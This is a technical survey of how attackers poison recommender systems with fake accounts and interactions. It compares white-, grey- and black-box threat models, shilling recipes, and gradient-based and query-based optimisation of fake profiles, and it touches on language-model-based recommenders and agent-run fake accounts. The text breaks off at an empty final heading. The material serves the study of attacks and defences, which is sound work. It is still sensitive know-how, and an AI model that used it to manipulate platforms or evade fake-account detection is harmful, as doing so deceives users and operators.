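# White-box and black-box threat models for manipulating recommender systems through user interactions

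## How interactions steer a recommender, and what an attacker may know

A recommender system picks a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse in full, such as videos on YouTube, products on Amazon or apps in a phone maker's store. Most such systems use collaborative filtering, which draws on the recorded behaviour of all users and needs no description of the items. Some of that behaviour is deliberate, such as ratings and comments, and some is a by-product of use, such as clicks, views and purchases. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and countermeasures, points out that good recommendations depend on a large pool of such data, and that outsiders can add to the pool if it is open. The target recommender is the system an attacker wants to influence, and the promoted item is the one the attacker wants more people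 to see. (Many papers call them the victim model and the target item.) How much the attacker has to know depends a good deal on how the system turns interactions into recommendations.

### From interactions to a list

The simplest method adds one to the count for a pair of items whenever the same person visits both, then shows on each item's page the items that have the highest counts with it. Researchers call this co-visitation, or association-rule-based recommendation. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) describes a version based on ratings, which recommends item B to a user who rated item A highly if many users rated both highly. The paper names YouTube as a service that has used this type of recommendation.

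Suppose visitors have viewed items A and B together 10 times, and A and T together only twice, so B ranks above T on A's page. An attacker who visits A and T together nine more times raises that pair's count to 11 and puts T first (eight visits would only tie). This requires no gradient or model parameters. The attacker does not need to know the counts either, because they can check A's page and keep visiting until the order changes. A real system may divide counts by an item's overall popularity, give old visits less weight, or ignore visitors that look suspicious. These measures change how many visits the attack takes and who has to make them, but a gradient would still help little. As Fang and colleagues note, some systems of this type count visits from anybody, so an attacker on those systems does not have to register an account.

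Matrix factorisation adds more steps between the interaction and the list. The data form a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating in the few cells where a user has rated an item. In MovieLens 100K, a set of film ratings used throughout this literature, 943 users and 1,682 films make about 1.6 million cells, of which 94% are empty. The model gives every user u a short list of numbers, the vector p(u), and every item i a vector q(i) of the same length d. It predicts a missing rating by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, so a user with vector (2, 0.5) and a film with vector (2, 1) give a predicted rating of 4.5. Training looks for vectors that minimise the sum of the squared errors, (r(u,i) − p(u)·q(i))², over the known ratings r(u,i), usually with a penalty on large vectors. The system then recommends the unrated items with the highest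 predictions. With clicks in place of ratings, training often works on pairs of items, one that the user clicked (i) and one that the user did not (j). It pushes the clicked item's score above the other's by minimising −log σ(s(u,i) − s(u,j)), where s is the predicted score and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A fake account adds one more row to this model's table. If it gives top ratings to T and to several films that thriller fans love, training has to fit those ratings too, and can do so by moving T's vector towards the thrillers' vectors. The predictions for T then rise among real thriller fans, even though they have done nothing new. How far they rise depends on all the other ratings in the table, on d and on the penalty, so an attacker can't work it out by counting visits. This makes a gradient useful, because it gives the change in the outcome for a small change in each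 fake rating.

Graph-based recommenders store interactions as a network, with users and items as nodes and ratings as the links between them. eBay and Huawei's app store have used them, according to Fang and colleagues. To make a list for user u, the system runs a random walk starting at u. At each step, the walk returns to u with a fixed restart probability α and otherwise follows a link chosen with probability proportional to its rating. The vector p, which gives the long-run share of time the walk spends at each node, satisfies p = (1 − α)Qp + αe, where Q holds the probabilities of following each link and e marks the starting user. The system recommends the items with the largest shares among those u has not rated. A fake account that rates both a well-connected film and T creates a two-step path from the film to T.

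A sequential recommender takes a user's recent interactions in order, much as a language model takes words, and scores every item as a candidate for the next place. Some recent ones are language models, with the history written into the prompt. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) counts this kind of time-ordered data among the inputs that attackers exploit. Enough fake accounts that go from A to T can make T the likely next item after A for everyone. The model also uses each user's history to produce that user's next recommendation, so an attacker who can write into a real person's history can change that person's recommendations without waiting for any training.

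### Injection, pollution and the attacker's aim

An injection attack adds interactions from accounts that the attacker controls to the data on which the operator trains the recommender. Older papers call this shilling, and newer ones call it data poisoning. Profile pollution alters a real user's recorded history, which changes that user's recommendations. Fang and colleagues use a distinction from machine-learning security to classify injection as a "training time" attack and pollution as a "testing time" attack. Injection can affect every user of the platform, whereas the attacker must repeat pollution for each user. The best-known pollution attack depended on cross-site request forgery, a flaw through which one website makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another. Fang and colleagues judge that this dependence makes the attack hard to carry out at scale.

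The boundary is somewhat blurred. *The Like Trap* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that browse a recommender's suggestions, conventionally describes shilling as usually aimed at the whole system and all its users. Its own attack relies on the platform's recommendation mechanism to amplify the effect of what the attacker planted.

Attackers also have different aims. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004), one of the first experimental studies of the subject, separates "push" attacks, which promote an item, from "nuke" attacks, which demote one. It adds a third aim, making all the recommendations worse until users give up on the system, which might suit a competing platform. Most later work studies only promotion. Fang and colleagues justify this focus on the grounds that a recommendation list has a fixed number of places, so an attacker can demote an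 item by promoting others above it.

It is hard to promote one item and demote its rivals at the same time. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, a 2005 workshop paper by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, gives the example of an author who wants her book to rise and rival books in the same genre to fall. If her fake readers give the rivals low ratings, they stop resembling the genre's real fans and lose their influence over what is recommended to those fans, who are the people she wants to reach.

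### Measuring an attack

Early studies measured how far an attack shifted the predicted rating of an item. Lam and Riedl objected that a user who looks at ten items is unaffected by a change in the prediction for the five-hundredth. The usual measure today is therefore the hit ratio:

HR@N = (real users whose top N recommendations contain the promoted item) ÷ (all real users in the test)

With 943 real users, not counting the fake accounts, an HR@10 of 0.01 means that about nine of them see the promoted item among their ten recommendations. Multiples of the hit ratio can mislead, because an obscure item starts near zero. The first gain that Fang and colleagues report in their paper is a rise of around 580 times, but it ends with fewer than 6% of users seeing the item. The starting hit ratio, averaged over ten promoted items, is 0.0001, or about half a user out of 5,073.

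Attack size is the number of fake accounts as a percentage of real users. In that study's two datasets, with 943 and 5,073 users, an attack size of 1% is about 9 and 51 accounts. On a platform with 100 million users, it would be a million. Attack size doesn't measure how much data the accounts add. In the study's standard setting, each fake account rates the promoted item and ten filler items, which connect the promoted item to real users' tastes. Nine such accounts add 99 ratings to the 100,000 in MovieLens, an increase of about 0.1%. In the larger but much sparser dataset, 51 accounts add 561 ratings to 48,843, an increase of more than 1% and over ten times the increase in MovieLens.

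### The parts of an attacker's knowledge

White-box access commonly means that the attacker knows the target recommender's algorithm and parameters. With grey-box access the attacker knows only the algorithm, and with black-box access the attacker knows neither. Fang and colleagues use these three levels, as does the review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The scheme is convenient, but it ranks attackers only by their knowledge of the model and leaves out the data, the outputs and the defences.

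An attacker may know the algorithm but not its parameters, which include both the settings an engineer chose, such as d or the restart probability, and the numbers that training produced, such as the user and item vectors. The attacker may have all, some or none of the training data. Regardless of how much data they have, they may be able to query the target recommender. Each query is one observation of its output, such as the list it shows to an account the attacker controls. The attacker may also know how the platform detects fakes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that staying hidden takes a fairly sophisticated understanding of the detection algorithms and the patterns they flag. The white-to-black scale does not include this knowledge.

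*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) describes a mixed case. Its "partial-knowledge" attacker knows that the target recommender uses matrix factorisation but not the vector length d (actually 64), and sees only some of the ratings, starting with those closest to the promoted item in the network of users and items.

These parts are separate, but knowing some of them can help an attacker approximate others. An attacker with the algorithm, its settings and all the training data can train a copy whose parameters will often serve nearly as well as the real ones. Fang and colleagues withhold only one parameter of their graph-based recommender from the grey-box attacker, the restart probability, and everything else follows from the ratings. An attacker who lacks the algorithm can still train a surrogate model, a recommender that stands in for the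 target, and use it to compute the fake accounts. The attack may then transfer, meaning that it also works on the real system.

The omissions do the most harm when an attack is labelled black-box. The black-box attacker of Fang and colleagues does not know the algorithm but has the entire rating matrix. In the survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, a black-box attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the users' past behaviour. Tzeng and co-authors (2021) address a similarly strict problem, attacking social websites with no prior knowledge of the algorithm or the historical data.

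Three papers from 2026 use other threat models. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents run a coordinated group of fake accounts. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) concerns recommenders built on a language model, where the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) may also be hidden from the attacker. In *GuardAgent* (2026), a paper on defence, the attacker rewrites the text that describes an item and does not change the interactions.

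| "Black-box" in | The model | The training data | The outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2018 | Algorithm unknown | Whole rating matrix known | Not used |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 review | Structure and parameters unknown | Not part of the definition; the review's overview marks black-box attacks as using it | Not part of the definition |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2024 survey | Architecture, prediction function and parameters unknown | Unknown | Data collected from the system can train a surrogate model |
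| *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, 2026 | Architecture, parameters and system prompt unknown | Part of the interactions known | A limited number of recommendation results |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 group attack | Parameters, gradients and training procedure unknown | The clean interaction matrix is an input to the attack procedure | Only the lists returned to the attacker's own fake accounts |
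| *GuardAgent*, 2026 | Access to inputs and outputs only | Public interactions and item descriptions | Queries and public recommendations |

The 2026 group attack assumes an attacker who knows a great deal about the data, though little about the model. The attacker's feedback comes only from the lists that its own accounts receive. But the published procedure starts from the clean interaction matrix, and one step ranks items by how often real users connected to the promoted item have rated them. An attacker could not do this from those lists alone.

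Whether an attacker can realistically obtain the full rating matrix depends on the platform. Fang and colleagues say that the matrix is usually public and that an attacker can collect it. But according to the 2024 survey, users are often reluctant to publish their preferences, so an attacker will commonly have only a small subset. Fang and colleagues' view fits a shop with signed public reviews much better than a video service, where viewing histories are private. A "black-box" result that relies on the full matrix may therefore be of little relevance to a video service.

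### What an attack costs

Lam and Riedl count acquiring knowledge as a separate demand on the attacker, alongside the number of accounts and ratings, the difficulty of interacting with the system, and computing power. They expected an attack tailored to one algorithm to need fewer resources for the same effect, but to require detailed knowledge of that algorithm and its settings. They did not test this intuition.

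Papers report the number of accounts an attack needs, called attack size, more often than any other requirement. Accounts are harder to get than the reported percentages suggest, because operators look for clusters of accounts behind one internet address. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that half of compromised machines maintain fewer than ten fake social network accounts each. At that rate, an attacker needs at least six machines for 51 accounts. Each account must then produce interactions. A click takes almost no effort, a rating may require getting past a CAPTCHA, and a purchase costs money.

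An attacker can use queries to make up for missing knowledge of the recommender, but each query shows only one account's list at one moment, and the operator can limit or log queries. Computation matters most for attacks that optimise the fake data. Fake accounts change the recommendations only after a model has trained on their data, so a method that compares many candidate sets of accounts has to train a model repeatedly or approximate the result.

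An attack also takes time, which is easy to overlook in simulations. A co-visitation count can change within the day, but if a platform retrains a large model once a week, today's fake accounts won't affect its recommendations until next week. The 2026 group attack adjusts its behaviour over 18 rounds, so it would last more than four months if each round had to wait for a weekly retraining.

Using more accounts, interactions and queries makes the operator more likely to detect the attack, and detection can waste the work and money already put into it. Knowledge of the model might therefore help mainly by letting an attacker use fewer of them.

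### Random, average and bandwagon attacks

The oldest attacks use recipes for fake profiles and compute no gradients. Researchers designed them for neighbourhood-based recommenders, which find the users most similar to you and recommend what those users liked. Burke and colleagues give an example with ratings between 0 and 1. Alice has rated four books 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The real user most like her rated the same books 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 and also rated Eve's book 0.0, so the system predicts that Alice will dislike Eve's book. Eve then adds a fake reader with exactly Alice's four ratings and a 1.0 for her own book. The fake reader becomes Alice's nearest neighbour, and the predicted rating changes from 0.0 to 1.0. Using the three nearest neighbours does not help when two of them are fakes.

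Eve needed to know real users' exact ratings. Burke and colleagues call this a perfect-knowledge attack and doubt that anyone could craft one so accurately in practice. The standard attacks require less knowledge.

In a random attack, each fake account gives the promoted item the top rating, picks its filler items at random, and draws their ratings from a normal distribution fitted to all the ratings on the site. The attacker has to know the mean and spread of those ratings. Lam and Riedl used a mean of 3.6 and a spread of 1.1, and added between 25 and 100 such accounts. Although they call this attack "naive", it used some knowledge of the algorithms under test. Those algorithms scaled down the similarity of users with few ratings in common, which would have given short profiles little influence, so the fake users rated every film outside the target set.

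An average attack also picks its filler items at random, but draws each rating from a distribution fitted to that item. This makes the fake users look more like real ones, and Burke and colleagues report that Lam and Riedl found the method significantly more effective than the random attack. The attacker needs to know the mean rating of every filler item, and ideally the spread as well. The means are often easy to find because many sites show the average rating next to the item, as the textbook slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* point out.

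The bandwagon attack fills part of the profile with high ratings for blockbusters, so that the fake user has something in common with many real users. An attacker can find the names of blockbusters in a newspaper. Implementations differ in what they count as popular. The variant that Fang and colleagues tested chose a tenth of the filler items for their high average ratings, rather than their number of ratings, and the rest at random.

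Later studies use these three attacks as baselines, but the margin by which an optimised attack beats them overstates the value of knowing the model. The three were designed for explicit ratings and nearest-neighbour recommenders, so some of their weakness against a graph-based or neural recommender comes from being outdated. On click data, the random and average attacks are identical, because they differ only in the ratings they give filler items and a click has no rating. The 2026 group attack, whose data record only whether a user interacted with an item, therefore has random and bandwagon baselines but no average one.

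## Mathematical analysis: choosing fake interactions with and without gradients

Random, average and bandwagon attacks fill in the fake profiles by a fixed rule. An optimised attack instead searches for the values of every entry in those profiles that most help the promoted item once the recommender has trained on them. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, write this search as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The survey of poisoning attacks and defences by Wang and colleagues uses the same form as its general definition of poisoning.

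### The attacker's problem

The attacker solves the outer problem, and the operator solves the inner one by training the recommender:

Outer: choose F to minimise L_attack(R), where R holds the predictions of the trained model for real users

Inner: θ* = the θ that minimises L_train(θ; X, F)

The right-hand column below gives the sizes in a small artificial dataset that Tang and colleagues built to test their method.

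| Symbol | Meaning | Size in the toy data |
|---|---|---|
| X | Real interactions, with a row per user, a column per item, 1 for an interaction and 0 for none | 900 × 300 |
| F | Fake interactions in the same format, with a row per fake account | 100 × 300 |
| θ | The numbers that training adjusts, here a vector of length 16 for each real user, fake user and item | 20,800 |
| θ* | The values of θ at the end of training, which depend on both X and F | 20,800 |
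| R | Predicted scores of all items for real users | 900 × 300 |
| L_train | Training loss, which is lower when the model fits X and F better | One number |
| L_attack | Attack loss, which is lower when the promoted item scores higher among real users | One number |

For a promoted item T, Tang and colleagues use the attack loss

L_attack = −Σ_u log [ exp(r(u,T)) ÷ Σ_i exp(r(u,i)) ]

where r(u,i) is the predicted score of item i for real user u. The fraction is T's share of the user's total score after exponentiation, and the loss falls as that share grows. The attacker cares about the hit ratio, but it makes a poor objective for this kind of search. It stays constant until T enters somebody's top ten and then jumps, so a small change in the fake data usually leaves it where it was.

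An attacker with a different aim needs only a different attack loss. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) uses the sum of the promoted items' predicted ratings, the total disturbance to all predictions, or a weighted mixture of the two. A negative weight on the disturbance describes an attacker who wants to promote an item without changing other recommendations much, so that nobody notices.

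An attacker cannot try every possible F. The toy data allow 2^30,000 fake tables, a number with more than 9,000 digits. Real attackers can create only so many accounts, and each account can plausibly interact with only so many items, but ten items for each of the 100 accounts still leaves over 10^1,600 combinations. Attackers usually get around this by treating each entry of F as if it could take any value between 0 and 1. The attacker trains the model on X and F, works out how a small increase in each entry would change the attack loss, moves all the entries in the direction that lowers the loss, rounds them back to 0 or 1, and repeats. Tang and colleagues do this 50 times, and round every value of 0.2 or more up to 1. Because of the rounding, even an exact gradient is calculated for a table slightly different from the one the attacker can submit.

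### Direct effect and training effect

Fake data can change a prediction in two ways, and the chain rule gives a term for each:

dL_attack/dF = ∂L_attack/∂F + (∂L_attack/∂θ*) × (dθ*/dF)

The direct term, ∂L_attack/∂F, measures how the attack loss would change with the fake data if the trained parameters stayed fixed. The product is the training term, which combines how the parameters change with the fake data and how the attack loss changes with the parameters.

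In matrix factorisation trained by small gradient steps, the direct term is zero because a real user's predicted score, p(u)·q(i), does not contain F. Fake interactions affect the score only by changing the vectors during training. In the random-walk recommender, the direct term is the whole gradient, because the fake ratings are links in the network that the walk follows and there are no trained vectors. An item-based autoencoder is a neural network that compresses all the interactions with an item, including fake ones, into a few numbers and reconstructs the full column from them. It has both terms, because the fake entries are inputs to the prediction and also affect the network's weights.

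A small example shows what the training term looks like. Suppose that vectors have length 1, that eight real users with p = 1 have each rated T two stars, and that one fake account, also with p = 1, rates it r stars. With a penalty weight of 1 and the users' vectors fixed, training sets T's vector to

q(T) = (8 × 2 + r) ÷ (1 + 9) = (16 + r) ÷ 10

Each extra fake star adds 0.1 to q(T), and therefore 0.1 to the predicted rating of every real user with p = 1. If 998 real users had rated T, the divisor would be 1,000 and an extra star would add only 0.001.

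In this example, the attacker needs to know the divisor, which depends on the penalty weight and the vectors of the people who rated T. An attacker who stole the deployed parameters but had no record of who rated what would still lack part of the formula. The useful gradient for an injection attack describes how training responds to new data, and a snapshot of the trained model does not contain it.

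### Differentiating the end of training

The difficult factor in the training term is dθ*/dF, because θ* is the outcome of an optimisation and usually has no simple formula. Li and colleagues work from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe what must be true at an optimum. For a smooth training loss without constraints, they require the slope of the loss to be zero with respect to every parameter. If the attacker changes F slightly, θ* has to move just enough to keep all those slopes at zero. Let H be the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to pairs of parameters, and let C hold the mixed second derivatives with respect to a parameter and a fake entry. Then

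H × (dθ*/dF) + C = 0, so dθ*/dF = −H⁻¹C

Even for a toy model with 20,800 parameters, H has about 433 million entries. In matrix factorisation, H also has no inverse as it stands, because rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves the training loss unchanged.

Li and colleagues avoid H by differentiating one vector at a time and holding the others fixed. For the vector of an item j and a fake account f, this gives

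dq(j)/dF(f,j) ≈ (λI + Σ p(u)p(u)ᵀ)⁻¹ p(f)

where λ is the penalty weight, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over all the real and fake users who rated j. The fraction in the one-number example is the same formula with vectors of length 1. The matrix to invert now has only as many rows as a vector has entries, 16 in the toy data.

The shortcut misses an important indirect effect of filler ratings, which change the fake account's vector and, through it, T's. This is how a fake thriller fan moves T towards the thrillers. With every other vector fixed, a filler rating changes the vectors of the filler film and the fake account, but not T's. Taken literally, the formulas therefore give a zero gradient for every filler rating when the attacker wants only to raise T's predicted rating. They are more informative when the attacker wants to disturb all the predictions, because every item's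 vector then affects the goal.

The basic version of Li and colleagues' method picks each fake user's items at random and uses the gradient only to set the ratings. Their alternative version starts from ratings drawn much as in an average attack. It then follows the gradient, with some random noise added and a penalty for departing from the items' usual ratings, and at the end keeps the entries with the largest absolute values. A single weight in the objective sets the balance between the strength of the attack and how closely the fake users resemble normal ones.

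Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the algorithm and all its settings. They justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They also think an insider could learn the algorithm without much difficulty. The assumption makes sense for an operator who wants to know the worst that could happen, though it gives no estimate of how likely such an attacker is.

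### Differentiating the training run

Tang and colleagues take a different route to dθ*/dF, called unrolling. Training consists of L small steps, and each step produces new parameters from the old ones:

θ(l+1) = θ(l) − α∇L_train(θ(l); X, F)

where α is the step size and ∇ takes the slope with respect to θ. The fake data appear in every step. The whole run is therefore one long formula leading from F to the final parameters, and automatic differentiation can follow the chain rule back through it from the last step to the first. Unrolling does not need training to have reached an optimum, which is convenient because operators often stop earlier.

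It also keeps the indirect effect of filler items, since each step starts from the vectors that the previous step moved.

Ordinary training can discard the old parameters after each step, but backpropagating through the training run needs them all. With L steps and m parameters, the storage and the extra time for one update of F both grow as O(Lm). The toy run has 100 steps and 20,800 parameters, so it stores about two million numbers, which a laptop can easily hold. A model with a billion parameters and 10,000 steps would need about 40 terabytes at four bytes per number. Tang and colleagues call exact computation impractical for large surrogate models with long training runs, and suggest going back through only the last τ steps, which reduces the storage and extra time to O(τm).

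They tested this on the toy data. The recommender was a form of matrix factorisation for clicks that fits both the zeros and the ones in the table but gives the ones 20 times the weight. The attacker's model was the same as the target recommender, so this was a white-box attack. Unrolling all 100 steps gave an HR@10 of 0.568 for the promoted item, or about 511 of the 900 real users. Going back through about 5% of the steps gave 0.368, or about 331 users. The accuracy of the ordinary recommendations hardly changed, so an operator monitoring only accuracy would have seen little sign of the attack.

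The shortened calculation achieved 65% of the full calculation's hit ratio while going back through a twentieth of the steps. Tang and colleagues warn that this proportion could differ on other data and models. The setting also makes the attack easier. One hundred fake accounts among 900 real users is an attack size of 11%. A list of ten covers a thirtieth of the catalogue, so random lists would already show T to about 30 users.

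More exact gradients did not always produce better attacks. With the item-based autoencoder, adding many unrolled steps to the direct term strengthened the attack, but unrolling all 100 steps was not the best setting. Tang and colleagues suspect that some error in the gradient helps the search escape poor local solutions, as random noise often does in neural network training. The attacker's problem has many such solutions, and a gradient gives only the downhill direction from the current one.

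### Did earlier attacks ignore training?

Tang and colleagues argue that earlier optimised attacks left out the training term and so understated what an attacker could do. They name the 2016 attack by Li and colleagues, the graph-based and influence-function attacks by Fang and co-authors, and Christakopoulou and Banerjee's *Adversarial Attacks on an Oblivious Recommender* (2019).

The charge needs qualifying for two of these. Li and colleagues start from the training term and explicitly differentiate the trained vectors. Their approximation then removes most of that term, because they hold real users' vectors fixed and a fake user's vector does not enter any real user's prediction. Only the response of the item vectors remains. Tang and colleagues count this as a direct effect because, with the user vectors fixed, the item vectors have a formula in the ratings that can be substituted into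 the prediction. They describe the calculation correctly, but "completely ignored" overstates what Li and colleagues left out. The graph-based attack is a clearer case, since a random-walk recommender has no training term to omit.

The criticism is more convincing as a warning about matrix factorisation and neural recommenders. An attack computed with a crude gradient can look weak on these models even though the attacker could still improve it. A study that compares such an attack with a black-box one will understate the value of white-box access.

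### Estimating the gradient from outputs

An attacker without the algorithm or its parameters can still try to find the gradient by experiment. Let f(F) be the attack loss after the recommender has trained on X and F. To evaluate f once, the attacker submits F, waits for the recommender to retrain, and measures how well T does. This measurement includes both the direct term and the training term, so the attacker never has to separate them. Measuring before retraining would capture only the direct term, which is zero for matrix factorisation.

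The simplest experiment is a finite difference. The attacker measures f once, changes one entry of F by a small amount h, measures again and divides the change in f by h. Repeating this for each of n entries takes n + 1 evaluations of f, counting the first.

A random-direction estimate changes all the entries together. The attacker draws a random vector u with one number per entry, and computes

g = [f(F + μu) − f(F)] ÷ μ × u

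where μ is a small step size. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives this as the estimator in wide use among query-based attacks on machine-learning models. It takes two evaluations whatever the size of F, which sounds like a bargain.

Suppose there are two entries and the true gradient is (3, 1). f rises at a rate of 4 in the direction (1, 1), so the estimate is (4, 4). It rises at a rate of 2 in the direction (1, −1), so the estimate is (2, −2). Each estimate is well off, but their average is exactly (3, 1). The average of their squared lengths is 20, twice the squared length of the true gradient. With n entries the factor is about n, and the attacker has to take much smaller steps so that the errors cancel out over time.

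*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) shows that, for smooth convex problems, methods based on random directions need at most about n times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods, where n is the number of variables. In these problems, every local minimum is also a global one. The 2017 journal version, by Nesterov and Spokoiny, gives the same factor.

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proved that no other algorithm can do much better in general, as measured by the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best achievable value. The results cover convex problems with random variation in the measurements.

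| Feedback at each step | Steps needed, up to constant factors | Relative to the full gradient when n = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 1/ε² | 1 |
| Two evaluations under identical conditions | n/ε² | 30,000 |
| One noisy evaluation | n²/ε² | 900 million |

With about n evaluations at each step, the attacker can progress as fast per step as with the full gradient, but the total number of evaluations is much the same as with pairs of evaluations. Duchi and colleagues point out that if computing each entry of a gradient took as much computation as evaluating the function once, using gradients would save no computation. The white-box attacker's advantage therefore comes from backpropagation, which computes all the entries together.

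The figure of 900 million is a worst case over a class of problems. For linear objectives, using one evaluation instead of two matters much less. None of these theorems applies directly to the attacker's problem, which is not convex for most modern recommenders. For non-convex problems, Nesterov's guarantee is only that the method approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and that point may be a poor attack.

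### What 30,000 entries cost

In the toy data, 100 fake users and 300 items make 30,000 entries. One finite-difference gradient needs 30,001 rounds of retraining and measuring. Backpropagation needs one training run and a pass back through it. Nesterov cites a general result that automatic differentiation takes at most about four times as much computation to produce a whole gradient as evaluating the function once, if there is enough memory for the intermediate results. On that estimate, finite differences need at least 7,500 times as much computation.

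At 30,001 retraining rounds per update to F, the 50 updates in the toy experiment would take 1,500,050 rounds by finite differences. With gradients, they would take 50 training runs, each with a backward pass. Random directions would let the attacker make the first update after two rounds, but by Nesterov's factor the attacker could need 30,000 times as many updates, so the total number of rounds would be no smaller.

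Gradient estimation works far better where an evaluation is quick. *ZOO* (2017) used it to attack image classifiers, where each evaluation only requires showing the model an altered picture. It still found the naive method impractical for large models, and made it workable by updating part of the picture after only a few evaluations. Cohen and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to recommenders that use product photographs, estimating from outputs how to alter a promoted item's picture so that its score rises. The picture is an input to the prediction, so the attacker can change it and check the output again without waiting for training, whereas an attacker who adds fake interactions has to wait for the model to be trained on them.

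An attacker who is free to experiment may need only a model's outputs to poison it. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020), a survey of optimisation methods, includes a test on a general machine-learning problem in which the attacker corrupts 15% of the training examples. It compares an attacker who has the details of the model with one who sees only its outputs, and reports that the poisoning can reduce accuracy significantly. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) reduces the computation in such problems by alternating one small step for the attacker with one for the model, instead of solving either side's problem completely. An outsider can't do this to a deployed recommender, because the operator decides when it trains and for how long.

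### The same experiment on a live platform

If a platform retrains once a week, 30,001 rounds take about 575 years. Extra computers do not shorten this, because the platform has only one current state and the attacker cannot test 30,000 alternatives on it in parallel.

Finite differences also assume that the attacker can undo each change before trying the next. The attacker may be unable to withdraw clicks and views once the platform has logged them, and deleting a review does not necessarily remove its influence from the model. If every trial interaction stays in place, each measurement starts from a different F. By the end of the toy experiment, all 100 fake accounts would have interacted with all 300 items, a pattern that would be useless and very easy to spot. Using fresh accounts for each trial would avoid this but require far more accounts.

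Clicks are also binary. The formulas call for a small change in an entry, but a black-box attacker can only add a click or leave it out. The attacker therefore measures the effect of a whole interaction, which may differ from the gradient that a white-box attacker computes.

An outsider also cannot measure L_attack directly, because it depends on predictions for real users that they cannot see. The attacker can only use the lists shown to accounts they control, and hope that these are representative of other users' lists. A list shows whether T is present, but not whether its score has risen slightly while still being too low for T to appear, so most single-click experiments would show no change.

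The lists can also change because real users keep adding interactions, and the platform may vary its recommendations on purpose to learn what people like. Suppose an attacker watches 100 accounts, T appears on each one's list with a 10% chance, and one more fake click would raise the expected number of appearances from 10 to 10.01. If the lists vary independently, the difference between two counts has a typical chance error of about 4.2. The attacker would have to average about 180,000 before-and-after comparisons to reduce that error to the size of the effect. Changing many entries together produces a larger effect and needs fewer comparisons, but the attacker can't tell which entries were responsible.

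This noise matters even more because the favourable factor of n in Duchi and colleagues' analysis requires both measurements in a pair to be made under the same random conditions, so that the shared variation cancels in the difference. On a live platform, the second measurement comes after the model has been trained again on data that includes another week of other people's behaviour. This is closer to the case of single noisy evaluations, where the number of steps can grow with n².

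### How attackers avoid the full search

The toy calculation overstates the practical gap between the two kinds of attacker, because an attacker does not have to search all 30,000 entries separately. The fake accounts are interchangeable, and an attacker could give them all the same profile. That leaves 300 entries, so estimating a gradient takes 301 rounds, or almost six years of weekly retraining. If the attacker sorts the items into 20 groups, such as film genres, and decides only how much of each group to include, estimating a gradient takes 21 rounds, or about five months. The attack is weaker if the groups are badly chosen, and more likely to be detected if the profiles look alike.

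Such savings depend on the attacker knowing something about how items and users relate. A cap on the total amount of fake data does not produce them by itself. Duchi and colleagues analysed a constraint of this kind and found that, with paired evaluations, the number of steps still grows almost in proportion to n.

A good starting point helps too. In these bounds, the number of steps rises with the square of the radius of the region the search must cover, so halving the radius cuts the steps to a quarter. An attacker might start from a bandwagon profile, or from fake users that a generative model has made to resemble real ones, and use queries only to adjust them. The theorems give the number of steps needed to get close to an optimum, but a seller may be content with any profitable rise in sales, so an attacker might stop well short of the best attack.

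With a surrogate model, an attacker can compute gradients by backpropagation and submit only the finished fake accounts, without querying the target recommender. *IndirectAD* (2025) uses a surrogate to optimise fake users around two items, the promoted item and a "trigger" item associated with it. It can try promoting many candidate items first, since failed trials on the surrogate use only computing time.

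According to *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gradient-based attacks are now the predominant kind, and they run on surrogate models because attackers cannot normally obtain the target recommender's gradients. The paper calls this setting grey-box, although its attacker knows the data but nothing about the target model. The gradient is exact for the surrogate, which is not the model the attacker wants to attack. When Xie and colleagues tested Tang and colleagues' method on a film dataset, the promoted items' hit ratio rose by 32% on the surrogate itself and by 16% to 22% on three other recommenders.

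Their remedy adds a third level to the bilevel problem. After training the surrogate, the attacker looks for a small change to its parameters that weakens the attack as much as possible, then optimises the fake data against this altered model. The idea is that an attack that works on the worst plausible recommender should also work on the others. This holds if the attacker can find the worst case among all plausible recommenders, but the method searches only near the surrogate's parameters, and no small change to those turns matrix factorisation into a graph neural network. The method may make an attack less dependent on one training result, but whether the attack works on a different kind of recommender has to be tested. Instead of using a fixed surrogate, other attackers learn from the target's outputs by reinforcement learning or model extraction, which need far fewer queries than estimating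 30,000 slopes.

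## Proved limits on manipulation, whatever the attacker knows

Operators rarely know how much an attacker knows, so some researchers have looked for guarantees that hold even against an attacker with all the data and the exact gradient. Such a guarantee limits the damage that a given number of fake accounts can do, however well the attacker solves the bilevel problem. The theorems define damage in different ways, and most of the definitions are poorly suited to an attacker who wants to promote a single item.

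### A bound on average distortion

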